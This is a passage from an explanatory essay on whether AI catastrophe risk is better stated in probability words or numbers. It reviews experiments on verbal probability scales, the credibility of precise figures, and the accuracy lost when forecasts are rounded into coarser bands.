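Ho and colleagues tested the IPCC scale with data from a large international survey. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the phrase was meant to convey. Although they could consult the IPCC's table as they read, only 27% of the best estimates from about 170 British participants and 25% of those from about 210 Australians fell inside the IPCC's range for the phrase.

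One explanation is that the committee chose ranges that don't match ordinary usage. To test this, Ho and colleagues built a scale from the answers of about 340 Americans. For each phrase, they drew curves, called membership functions, showing how well every probability from 0 to 100% fits it. They averaged the curves across people and gave each phrase the range where its curve was higher than any other phrase's. On this scale "very likely" starts at 75% instead of 90%. The new ranges contained 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, many more than the official ranges did. At least half the estimates in each country still fell outside them, because people use the same phrases differently.

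Professionals also had trouble. In a second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each multiple of 10% from 0% to 100% fitted eight phrases. Ho and colleagues used the ratings to build another scale and tested it on 27 British analysts. On average, the British analysts' readings agreed with the new scale 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for their own country's scale. Some of the gain probably comes from the new scale's wider ranges, since the official scales give several phrases ranges so narrow that readings easily fall outside them.

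Another possible remedy is to make sure readers see the official range. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. One was that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. A quarter of the participants saw only the phrases. The others could click through to a table of the official ranges, hover over a phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside the phrase.

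The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. If a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no guidance, 39% with the table, 40% with the hovering text and 66% with brackets. The table helped little partly because fewer than half the participants who had it ever opened it, and those who did looked up only two of the eight phrases on average.

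If readers rely on the numbers in the brackets, the phrase may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in the US and Canada, who read about 1,000 displaced civilians in a fictional humanitarian crisis. An intelligence analyst forecast that half of the civilians would survive or, in another version, die. Participants saw the probability of this as a phrase ("likely" or "unlikely"), a range (60–90% or 10–40%), or both. All of them had first seen NATO's scale, but half of those who got only a phrase had seen it without the numbers. The table shows how often participants' best estimates fell inside the official range in each experiment, excluding people who saw the scale without numbers.

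| What readers saw | Wintle and colleagues | Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, no scale | 59% | – |
| Phrase, with the scale available separately | 64% | 40% |
| Phrase and range together | 82% | 69% |
| Range alone | – | 69% |

Adding the phrase to the range made no difference. With the phrase alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, mainly because 37% of the people who saw only a phrase answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both and 6% of those who saw only numbers. Many of them may have meant "I don't know". About one in nine gave 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimate, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people don't translate probability words into numbers at all.

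The scenario may have exaggerated the problem, because a forecast about "half" of the civilians could prompt readers to answer 50%. But every version used that word, and agreement was still worse with phrases when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered 50%. Their result is also awkward for defenders of numbers, because about three in ten people who had just read "60–90%" or "10–40%" gave a best estimate outside that range.

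### Calculating with words

People given several probabilities often have to combine them. In four experiments reported in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) had a total of 783 participants, some of them intelligence analysts, average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Participants given exact numbers were more accurate and consistent than those given words, partly because they calculated more and guessed less. Numeric ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 were no easier to work with than words.

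This matters because many arguments about AI catastrophe are chains of steps. In *AI Survival Stories*, doom requires four safeguards to fail. Suppose an expert calls each failure "likely", given that the earlier safeguards have failed. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so the chance that all four fail is between about 9% (0.55⁴) and about 41% (0.8⁴). Few readers would work out from the words alone that four "likely" steps lead to an outcome the directive would call "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

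Words also distort how people combine experts' opinions. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, describes research in which people tended to average numeric forecasts but count verbal ones. A listener who hears "likely" from two experts can therefore end up more confident than either of them, while a listener who hears 70% from both tends to settle at about 70%.

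### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

A probability phrase can also imply advice. "There is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" and "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" may describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to the possibility that the catastrophe happens, and the second to the possibility that it doesn't. Psychologists call this property directionality. Phrases such as "a small chance" and "some possibility" are positive, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "quite uncertain" are negative.

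Whether a phrase is positive or negative affects what people decide. Wintle and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of working as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had given the two phrases the same numeric probabilities. Dhami and Mandel's review reports a similar effect for climate risks, where people took more precautions after reading positive phrases and raised more false alarms as a result. The chiefs' phrase, "a fair chance of success", is also positive, but Directive 203 would have labeled their 30% "unlikely".

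Some negative phrases even suggest that the event won't happen. According to the European food safety guidance *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people most often use "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that never occur. For example, they might call an exam grade improbable if no student has ever received it, but not if only a few have. When a number was added, people still tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range if the word came first, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", but not if the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)".

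The research in Dhami and Mandel's review indicates that numbers also direct attention, much as positive phrases do, so "a 2% chance of extinction" draws attention to extinction. Someone who wanted to emphasize survival could say "a 98% chance of survival". But a listener can convert either number into the other by subtraction, and there is no reliable way to convert between "a small chance" and "unlikely". Positive phrases also pushed people towards precaution more than equivalent numbers did.

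### The case for words

People have better reasons to prefer words to numbers than avoiding being proved wrong. Most find words easier and more natural, and children learn to talk before they learn to count. Speakers also tend to use words for uncertainty that comes from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers for uncertainty that comes from variation in the world, as with draws from an urn. By that convention, words suit a credence about AI, and a percentage may wrongly suggest that it is based on counted frequencies. Words also don't imply that the speaker can distinguish a 15% chance from a 14% one.

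Extra precision may also be of no use to the listener. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, recalls analysts debating whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. Numbers can be ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues point out that listeners may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal terms and numeric ranges, adds that people's intuitive probabilities are often overconfident.

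The last point applies equally to a phrase from the same speaker, because the phrase rests on the same judgement. Putting an overconfident 5% into words hides the number without making the speaker less confident, and Friedman and colleagues found that making forecasts coarser reduced their accuracy. The argument from vagueness is stronger, because a vague belief seems to call for a vague statement. But listeners each interpret a vague phrase in their own way, and members of Kent's board whose estimates were 60 points apart could all sign the same sentence. A range such as "between 5% and 20%" also expresses a vague belief, and it lets everyone see how vague the belief is.

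People with weaker number skills are also worse at telling probability phrases apart, according to a review by Dhami and Mandel. They suggest that some speakers are therefore mistaken to choose words for the sake of listeners who are bad at maths. They also report that most speakers prefer to use words, while most listeners prefer to hear numbers. Dhami and Mandel favour exact numbers for consequential decisions, but allow that when a problem has several layers of uncertainty, exact figures may misrepresent the evidence and a numeric range may be the best option.

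Resistance to numbers can also fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its probability phrases between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members objected at first that readers would think someone had calculated the numbers scientifically. According to Alan Barnes, who led the trial, the members got used to the numbers and became clearer about their uncertainty.

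### 2% and 15% in official language

The official scales and Kent's table would give the following phrases for the median LEAP expert's 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and for Lina Khan's 15%.

| Figure | US Directive 203 | NATO | IPCC | Kent's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | "remote" or "almost no chance" | "highly unlikely" | "very unlikely" | "almost certainly not" |
| 15% | "very unlikely" | "unlikely" | "unlikely" | no phrase |

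A reader who looks up the phrases in Directive 203 can recover a range of 1–5% for LEAP's figure and 5–20% for Khan's. The reader then knows that Khan's is higher, but little about how much higher. Khan's figure is 7.5 times LEAP's, but the phrases also fit two almost equal probabilities, or one 20 times the other.

Readers who don't see the scale may not even rank the phrases in the intended order. For the Canadian analysts in Ho and colleagues' study, the probability that best fitted "remote chance" averaged 23%, slightly higher than the 19% for "very unlikely". A few very high answers probably pulled both averages up, but the full curves for the two phrases were also practically indistinguishable. "Almost no chance" may be clearer than "remote chance", though Wintle and colleagues' participants also took it to mean more than the official 1–5%.

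Translating the numbers into words also changes their tone. Geoffrey Hinton means his 10–20% as a warning, like a 10% chance that a car will roll over. Under Directive 203, both human extinction and the car accident would be "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring. Dario Amodei's 25% would become "unlikely". LEAP's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 falls below the lowest range on the scale.

Phrases people use about AI are often harder to translate into numbers than the official ones, because no scale defines them. The experiments used statements about climate, geopolitics and refugees, so we can't tell from them how readers interpret Christiano's "meaningful risk", but readers disagreed about Kent's "serious possibility" and may disagree about this phrase too. Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" at least ranks two risks, which some phrases don't, but readers can get a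 probability from it only if they already have one for nuclear war.

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Egg Syntax proposed standard probability terms for writing about AI safety. Judging by the experiments, shared terms would help mainly if writers put the numbers beside them every time, since most readers won't look up a table. The terms would also have to divide low probabilities more finely than Directive 203 does, since it has only two steps between 1% and 20%, where many of the AI figures lie. Wintle and colleagues see a case for reserving some phrases for very small ranges such as 0–1%, but warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven phrases.

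## Whether numbers make a judgement seem better founded than it is

A percentage makes clear what probability the speaker has in mind, which a phrase often fails to do. Critics worry that it also makes the speaker's evidence look better than it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this might happen because most probabilities people come across do rest on some method, so people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it is a number.

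In an online discussion of forecasting, a commenter imagined telling a man in a pub that there was a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan. The man would probably take the speaker for an expert, because he couldn't see how anyone else could be so exact. He would be less impressed by "a 10% chance". The speaker might know nothing about Sudan in either case, but by saying 12.4% they imply that they have enough information to rule out 10%.

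Readers may draw the same inference from Liam Robins's 17.42%. They are less likely to draw it from Lina Khan's 15%, because it is round, but 15% may still sound better founded than "a real risk" would. Researchers have compared exact numbers with round ones, and numbers with words, and the results differ.

### Exact and round numbers

The psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found an effect much like the one in the pub. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that their participants judged people who gave exact answers, such as "2,611 miles", to be more confident than people who gave round ones, such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people played a paid game in which they guessed the prices of goods. After seeing audience members' suggestions, the players chose advisers for later rounds, and they preferred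 people who had suggested exact prices, such as "$63", to people who had suggested round ones, such as "$60". Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the players were responding to apparent confidence, not expertise, and that a charlatan could exploit this.

Exact numbers have a similar effect in bargaining. According to *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others*, negotiators who make precise offers seem better informed and get counteroffers closer to their own offers. But *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* also cites research in which people preferred round numbers, apparently because those are easier to take in.

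A much larger experiment, using percentages, found that extra decimal places did not make an estimate more believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that estimated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. After 11 or 17 questions, the site gave each person a randomly chosen result of about 2%, with up to three decimal places (2% or 2.133%, for example). People found the plain 2% slightly more believable, although the number of decimals explained only about 0.3% of the variation in their ratings. When they then saw a second estimate with a different number of decimals, large majorities thought the two were equally believable and equally scientific. People also trusted the result no more after 17 questions than after 11, though a longer questionnaire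 would have given the site more information.

These findings are compatible if listeners treat exactness as a clue to what a person knows. Someone who guesses $63 instead of $60 presumably has a reason, whereas a website's programmer chooses how many decimals it displays.

Precision is often a good clue to an estimate's accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates people made under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. People were also more confident in these estimates, and the number of figures provided information that their explicit confidence ratings did not.

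It fails when the digits come only from arithmetic, as Robins's did. The average of several people's rough guesses usually has decimals, even if everyone gave a round number. But a decimal point doesn't always mean exactness. The median LEAP expert's 0.3% has one significant figure, and whole percentages can't express a probability that small.

Rounding can also mislead. A commenter in *confidence confusion*, a LessWrong discussion, considers a speaker whose best estimate is 31.5%. The commenter argues that, with most audiences, the speaker must either say 31.5% and mislead them about how certain the estimate is, or say 30% and mislead them about the estimate itself. Robins finds this choice easy, since 17% is hardly different from 17.42%. Speakers can also say how much their figure would probably change if they thought about it longer, though none of these experiments tested whether listeners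 would take that in.

*Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments on how people judge a speaker who says "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" or "fifty minutes". Exact and approximate wording had different effects on impressions of the speaker's status and solidarity with others, and these effects depended on the kind of conversation. This fits Axios's observation that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab but sound like an engineer's estimate outside it.

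### Acting on numbers

Most AI figures in public debate are round, so the comparison with words matters more for them. Jeffrey Friedman, lead author of *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), had already tested that comparison with Lerner and Zeckhauser. Their paper, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), surveyed 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. The professionals were studying at the National War College or Air University, two American military institutions. About six in ten were US officers at or just below the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilian officials or foreign officers.

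The researchers turned the worry about "illusions of rigor" into three predictions about people who receive numbers instead of words:

- They will be readier to support a proposed action. People dislike betting on unknown odds, and a number can make the odds seem known.
- They will give the analysts' estimates more weight, so good odds will raise their support and bad odds will lower it.
- They will see less need to gather information before deciding.

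Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. In one version of the rescue, analysts had traced three American aid workers held by ISIS to a compound in Manbij, Syria. The analysts judged it "likely" that the hostages were there, "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were, and "unlikely" that the raid would wound or kill civilians nearby. Other participants read 65%, 80% and 35% instead. In both versions the analysts stressed that their judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the raid and for waiting for more information. Other versions of each scenario gave better or worse odds.

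| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 at the National War College | all three | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 208 at the National War College | hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 at Air University | hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| About 1,460 online | all three | −0.45 |

All three predictions failed. Numbers did not consistently raise support in any version of any scenario, and support was no higher when good odds were given as percentages than as phrases. People who received numbers were also more willing to wait. At Air University, support for waiting averaged 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words. The drop in support for acting is less certain among the professionals than among the online participants, because at the War College the drop across all scenarios was too small to distinguish from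 chance.

Another possible explanation for the caution is that the numbers conveyed worse odds than the phrases. Earlier research, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, found that people typically read "likely" as 69%, "very likely" as 85% and "unlikely" as 16%. A participant who read the phrases that way would have given the rescue a 59% chance of success (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians. With the numbers, those chances were 52% (0.65 × 0.80) and 35%, which is a reason to be warier of the raid whatever one thinks of the analysts' methods. However, participants saw the seven phrases laid out in order, which may have brought their readings closer to the intended ones.

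The experiment also tested the illusion of rigour only through its effects. Participants did not rate how good they thought the analysts' evidence was. They did rate their confidence in their own decisions, which was slightly higher when they saw numbers, but the difference could be due to chance.

It's hard to say what the added caution would mean for AI. The percentages in the scenarios were about how a particular plan might turn out, whereas Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is about a danger and isn't tied to any plan. So a cautious reader might want either to slow AI development or to know more before restricting it. Someone who sees only "10%" in a headline also gets no reminder that the judgement is subjective.

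### Choosing the number

A second experiment by Friedman and colleagues supports a different version of the objection, that giving a number misleads the person who gives it. Some scholars think analysts naturally reason about uncertainty in words, so giving percentages is like speaking a second language. This could make their estimates less accurate, perhaps too timid or too bold.

The War College students and the other half of the online participants judged how likely 35 statements were to be true. Thirty of the statements had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Participants answered either in percentages or with one of the seven phrases. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers converted every answer to the same seven levels before calculating Brier scores.

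Percentages were less accurate than phrases, with an average Brier score 14% worse among the professionals and 11% worse online. Other ways of converting phrases into numbers reduced the gap, in one case to 6% and 4%, but did not remove it. Percentages did worse because people were overconfident when they used them. The professionals' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for their phrases. Once the researchers accounted for the harm done by these more extreme answers, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

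The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap between percentages and phrases. Among participants whose scores were better than the median, the two did about equally well. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the others lacked motivation, and that training or more effort would help. They also say the phrases may have made people look more cautious than they were. "Remote" covered everything from 0 to 14% on the scale, but a participant might have reserved it for chances of one in a hundred and called a 5% chance "very unlikely". The researchers would then have scored the answer as more cautious than the participant's actual belief.

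If the effect is real and carries over to AI, someone pressed for a p(doom) at a workshop may name a number further from 50% than they would have implied in words. This would affect a confident 0.1% as well as a confident 90%.

A later, larger study seems to contradict this. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements from surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most officials gave percentages, but a randomly chosen group in four of the surveys used phrases instead.

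| What the officials said about a statement | Share of such statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of being true | 57% |
| 10% chance of being true | 32% |
| "Almost certain" to be true | 68% |
| "Remote chance" of being true | 12% |

Friedman concluded that the officials had similar biases in words and in numbers. The 2017 experiment measured which format produced larger errors, while the 2025 analysis mainly checked whether the same biases appeared in both. The table is compatible with officials being badly overconfident in words and somewhat worse in percentages. Statements given a "remote chance" turned out to be true about as often as they should have if the phrase means 0–14%, whereas statements given a 10% chance were true more than three times as often as they should have been. The comparison is rough because the phrases have no fixed meaning and the percentages come from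 more groups of officials.

For a listener, the speaker's overconfidence is a bigger problem than the format. Someone who distrusts "90%" but accepts "almost certain" from the same official will still be wrong about a third of the time. The officials were giving quick survey answers, not writing finished intelligence reports, and some of their error was easy to correct. Those who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had a better average Brier score than those who didn't (0.274 against 0.291).

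Friedman found another bias that could affect AI figures. He asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, because people overestimated the chance of whichever claim they were asked about. If people make the same error about AI, asking them for the chance of extinction will produce a higher figure than asking for the chance of survival and subtracting the answer from 100%.

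### Credibility before and after the outcome

Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in experiments that forecasters who gave a low probability to something that then happened kept more of their credibility if they had used a number than if they had said "unlikely". In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested whether numbers make forecasters seem more credible in general, in two experiments with 258 and 601 people.

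Their participants imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or put the chance at about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants imagined acting on the forecast and learned what the stock did. They then rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

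When the adviser had given a low probability, the number was more credible than the word if the stock rose anyway, as in the earlier research, but less credible if the stock fell. After a high-probability forecast, the choice between number and word made no difference, whether the stock rose or fell. Both experiments produced this pattern, and numbers had no overall advantage in either.

Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to the advice that listeners infer from a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit if not buying proves right and the blame if it proves wrong. "A 20% chance of rising" is less clearly a recommendation, so the outcome affects the adviser's reputation less. In the second experiment, once the researchers accounted for whether the implied advice had proved right, the size of the forecasting error had almost no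 relation to credibility.

With extinction, people can only give such ratings if humanity survives. If the pattern held, a forecaster who had called extinction by 2036 "unlikely" would seem more credible after a decade without it than one who had said "10%", even if both had meant the same thing. We don't yet know the outcome of AI forecasts, and Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference between words and numbers before the outcome was known. Collins and Mandel asked about credibility only after the outcome because they doubted that participants had enough information to judge it earlier.

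Giving a single number for an outcome that nobody can calculate can even make a speaker seem less credible. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle", which the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed, that a statement should be only as precise as its subject allows. Human extinction is an obvious candidate for such an outcome, but the experiments here can't show whether readers apply the principle to it. They dealt with stocks, kidney cancer, military raids and national economies, which are familiar enough that a listener can reasonably assume somebody has records. None used a figure for something that has never happened. A direct test would give different readers the same AI forecast as "17.42%", "15%" or "a real risk", and ask what evidence they thought the forecaster had.

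### An optimist at 15%

Readers can also take a number too lightly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered when Lina Khan called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would call someone a techno-optimist only at about a thousandth of that figure, or 0.015%. They argue that few people are trained to use very small or very large numbers in a decision, and that most sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small". Policymakers thus turn experts' percentages, which began as vague fears, back into vague impressions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the numbers. They praise the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which contains no numbers, for its bluntness, although they strongly disagree with it.

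A person who feels reassured on hearing 15% has underrated the danger, which is a different mistake from overrating the speaker's evidence, as the man in the pub did. The listener could make this mistake even if the evidence were excellent. Khan may also have understood 15% and been comparing herself with people who give much higher figures. She and the experts would then have disagreed only about what counts as optimism. They could see that they disagreed because she gave a number. If she had said only that she was an optimist and thought doom unlikely, the experts might well have agreed.

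## Whether fine distinctions carry information: the geopolitical forecasting test

Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance. One way to find out is to take many forecasts whose outcomes are known, round them, and see whether they become less accurate. If the small differences between forecasts were only noise, rounding should not reduce accuracy. Friedman and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Their result is the main evidence against the view that numeric probabilities are finer than human judgement can support.

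The blurring, called coarsening, replaces each probability with the midpoint of a wider band, which is in effect what a word such as "unlikely" does. Friedman and colleagues call the accuracy lost this way the "returns to precision".

### What coarsening should cost

The expected Brier score of a forecast is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *q* is the stated chance and *p* is the true chance. For a calibrated forecaster, *q* equals *p*, so the first term is zero. Coarsening the forecast to the midpoint *m* of its band changes that term to (*m* − *q*)², so the expected score worsens by that amount.

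Seven equal bands are each about 14.3 percentage points wide. A forecast of 2% falls in the lowest band, and rounding it to the midpoint of 7.1% adds 0.0514², or 0.0026, to the expected score. A forecast of 15% falls just inside the second band, and rounding it to the midpoint of 21.4% adds 0.0643², or 0.0041. The second increase is larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the original expected score, which is 0.1275 for a calibrated 15% forecast and 0.0196 for a calibrated 2% forecast.

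| Scale | 2% becomes | Rise in expected score | 15% becomes | Rise in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 (seven unequal bands) | 3% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Seven equal bands | 7.1% | 13% | 21.4% | 3% |
| Three equal bands | 16.7% | 110% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Two equal bands | 25% | 270% | 25% | 8% |

With three bands, the two forecasts become identical. This barely worsens the expected score of the 15% forecast, which was already near the band's midpoint, but it more than doubles that of the 2% forecast. The official American scale worsens both scores only slightly, because its bands are narrow near 0 and 100%.

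The accuracy lost to rounding also shrinks quickly as the bands get narrower. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly across bands of width *w*, the loss averages *w*²/12, which is 0.021 for two bands, 0.0093 for three, 0.0017 for seven and 0.0007 for eleven. Each further division of the scale therefore improves accuracy less than the one before, and the improvement takes more forecasts to detect.

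All this assumes that forecasters are calibrated. Suppose an overconfident forecaster says 2% about events that happen 8% of the time. Coarsening those forecasts to 7.1% brings them closer to the truth and improves the expected score by nearly 5%. It helps whenever the events happen more than about 4.6% of the time, the midpoint between 2% and 7.1%. Extra precision can therefore make forecasts less accurate, and only data can show whether it does.

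### The tournament

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, the sponsor asked questions such as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, or whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. It chose questions for their relevance to foreign policy rather than their suitability for statistical modeling, but they had to be worded precisely enough for judges to record an outcome.

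Friedman and colleagues analyzed forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from the 1,832 people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. They were volunteers with an average age of 40. Most were American men, and over half had postgraduate training. The project had randomly assigned some to work alone and others in teams, and had given a random subset an hour of training on topics such as base rates and cognitive biases.

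At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters". Their later forecasts generally stayed better than other people's, so they had not simply been lucky. They tended to know more about foreign policy than other participants and to be better with numbers, but they weren't necessarily experts on the subjects they forecast. They shared a willingness to approach each problem flexibly and draw on many kinds of information.

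The researchers scored the original forecasts, coarsened them into bands and scored them again. They used two bands to represent verbs such as "we assess", which tell a reader only that a statement is probably true, and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They used seven to represent the official phrases, first with the equal bands of an older scale and then with the unequal bands of Directive 203.

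Many of the 888,328 forecasts were near-duplicates, since people answered the same questions and revised their own answers. Treating them all as independent would have made tiny differences look certain. The researchers instead averaged each group's scores on each question, which reduced the sample to at most 380 observations, and then measured the percentage change for each question. For example, if a group's score on one question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss of accuracy was 25%.

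### The losses

The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before coarsening | Directive 203 | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
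| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Coarsening the forecasts made every group less accurate on average, and better forecasters lost more accuracy. Even untrained people working alone lost 15% in accuracy when only two bands were left. This is evidence against the idea that subjective probabilities about world politics are too rough to be worth stating. Someone who writes "we assess" or gives only a confidence level, instead of stating a probability, throws away information.

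The losses from the official phrases are much smaller. A loss of 0.7% would add only about 0.001 to a forecasting score of 0.153, but it is statistically reliable because it recurs on most questions. With seven equal bands, the mean loss of 1.9% for all forecasters could be due to chance, although the median loss of 1.2% is reliable. So the case for whole percentages over seven well-chosen bands depends largely on the best forecasters' results.

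Even the superforecasters' losses look larger than they are because their original scores were so low. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, and an ordinary forecaster gives it 20%. They score 0.0001 and 0.04. With two bands, both forecasts become 25% and score 0.0625. The ordinary forecaster's score has risen by 56% and the superforecaster's by 62,400%, but the superforecaster's absolute loss is less than three times as large. Coarsening has still erased the superforecaster's entire advantage.

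A few such questions can pull up an average, which is why the superforecasters' means are about four times their medians in the last three columns. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, separated out "lay-ups", estimates of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's close. Rounding these estimates into two bands raised the superforecasters' average score by more than 80,000%. With seven equal bands, excluding the lay-ups reduced their mean loss from 37.7% to 22.3% and their median loss from 9.9% to 7.6%. Easy late forecasts therefore inflate the average loss but don't account for all of it.

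Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, commented on the earlier work in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, a piece for the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities. She accepted that concerns about false precision "can be real", but said that in geopolitical forecasting, using too few categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful people.

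### How many bands people can use

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely people could divide the scale. They rounded each person's forecasts into two bands, then three, then more, and recorded the smallest number of bands at which the rounded forecasts were no longer detectably worse than the originals.

For the average superforecaster this number was 11.3, which means bands about 9 points wide. That is far fewer than the 101 bands of a whole-percentage scale, but it is enough to answer Lowenthal, since a forecaster who can use bands of that width can usually tell 60% from 70%. For the average person in the 2015 version, superforecasters included, the number was only 3.8, so the test gives no evidence that a typical participant could tell 60% from 70%.

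When the researchers pooled forecasters and analysed each question separately, the number of bands averaged 6.1. It exceeded seven on 42% of questions, where official phrases would have detectably reduced accuracy. On the other 58%, the test detected no loss of accuracy from using seven equal bands.

These thresholds are minimums. Someone who has made only 30 forecasts may seem unable to use more than three bands because 30 forecasts can't reveal a small loss from rounding. People who answered more questions did have higher thresholds, but the researchers couldn't separate the benefit of practice from the effect of having more data. Even when the threshold is 11 bands, finer distinctions may still carry information. A forecaster who is unsure whether 10% or 20% is right, but leans towards 10%, may do slightly better by saying 13% than by rounding to 10%, though the gain would be too small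 to detect. Rounding a perfectly calibrated 17.42% to 17% loses less than 0.00002.

About 49% of the participants' forecasts were multiples of ten, and another 25% were other multiples of five. Friedman and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people left to themselves prefer more detail than phrases allow, since multiples of five give 21 values and the official scales give seven phrases. But because about three quarters of the forecasts were already round numbers, the experiment mostly compares steps of five or ten points with bands of 14 points or more. It provides much less evidence about whether the difference between 15% and 16% carries information.

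After accounting for skill, practice and training, the researchers detected no relation between the share of a person's forecasts that weren't multiples of ten and the number of probability bands that person could use. Welsh and colleagues found that more exact estimates tend to be more accurate. That may hold for many kinds of guesses, but in this test exactness wasn't a useful sign of who could make fine distinctions.

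Forecasting skill was a much better predictor. The hour of training also added about two thirds of a band, and working in a team added roughly half a band. Education, numeracy and scores on tests of reasoning made no detectable difference after the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. This counts against using Kent's division of analysts into poets and mathematicians to excuse the poets from giving numbers. Poets may dislike numbers, but the data don't show that their estimates would be worthless.

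### Low probabilities

Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are low, so the results for low forecasts are more relevant to them than the overall averages. Friedman and colleagues repeated the seven-band test separately for each band. The table shows the mean loss, with the median in brackets, for the lower part of the scale. The upper part mirrors it, because a 10% chance that something happens is a 90% chance that it doesn't.

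| Original forecast | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) |
| 15–28% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) |
| 29–42% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) |

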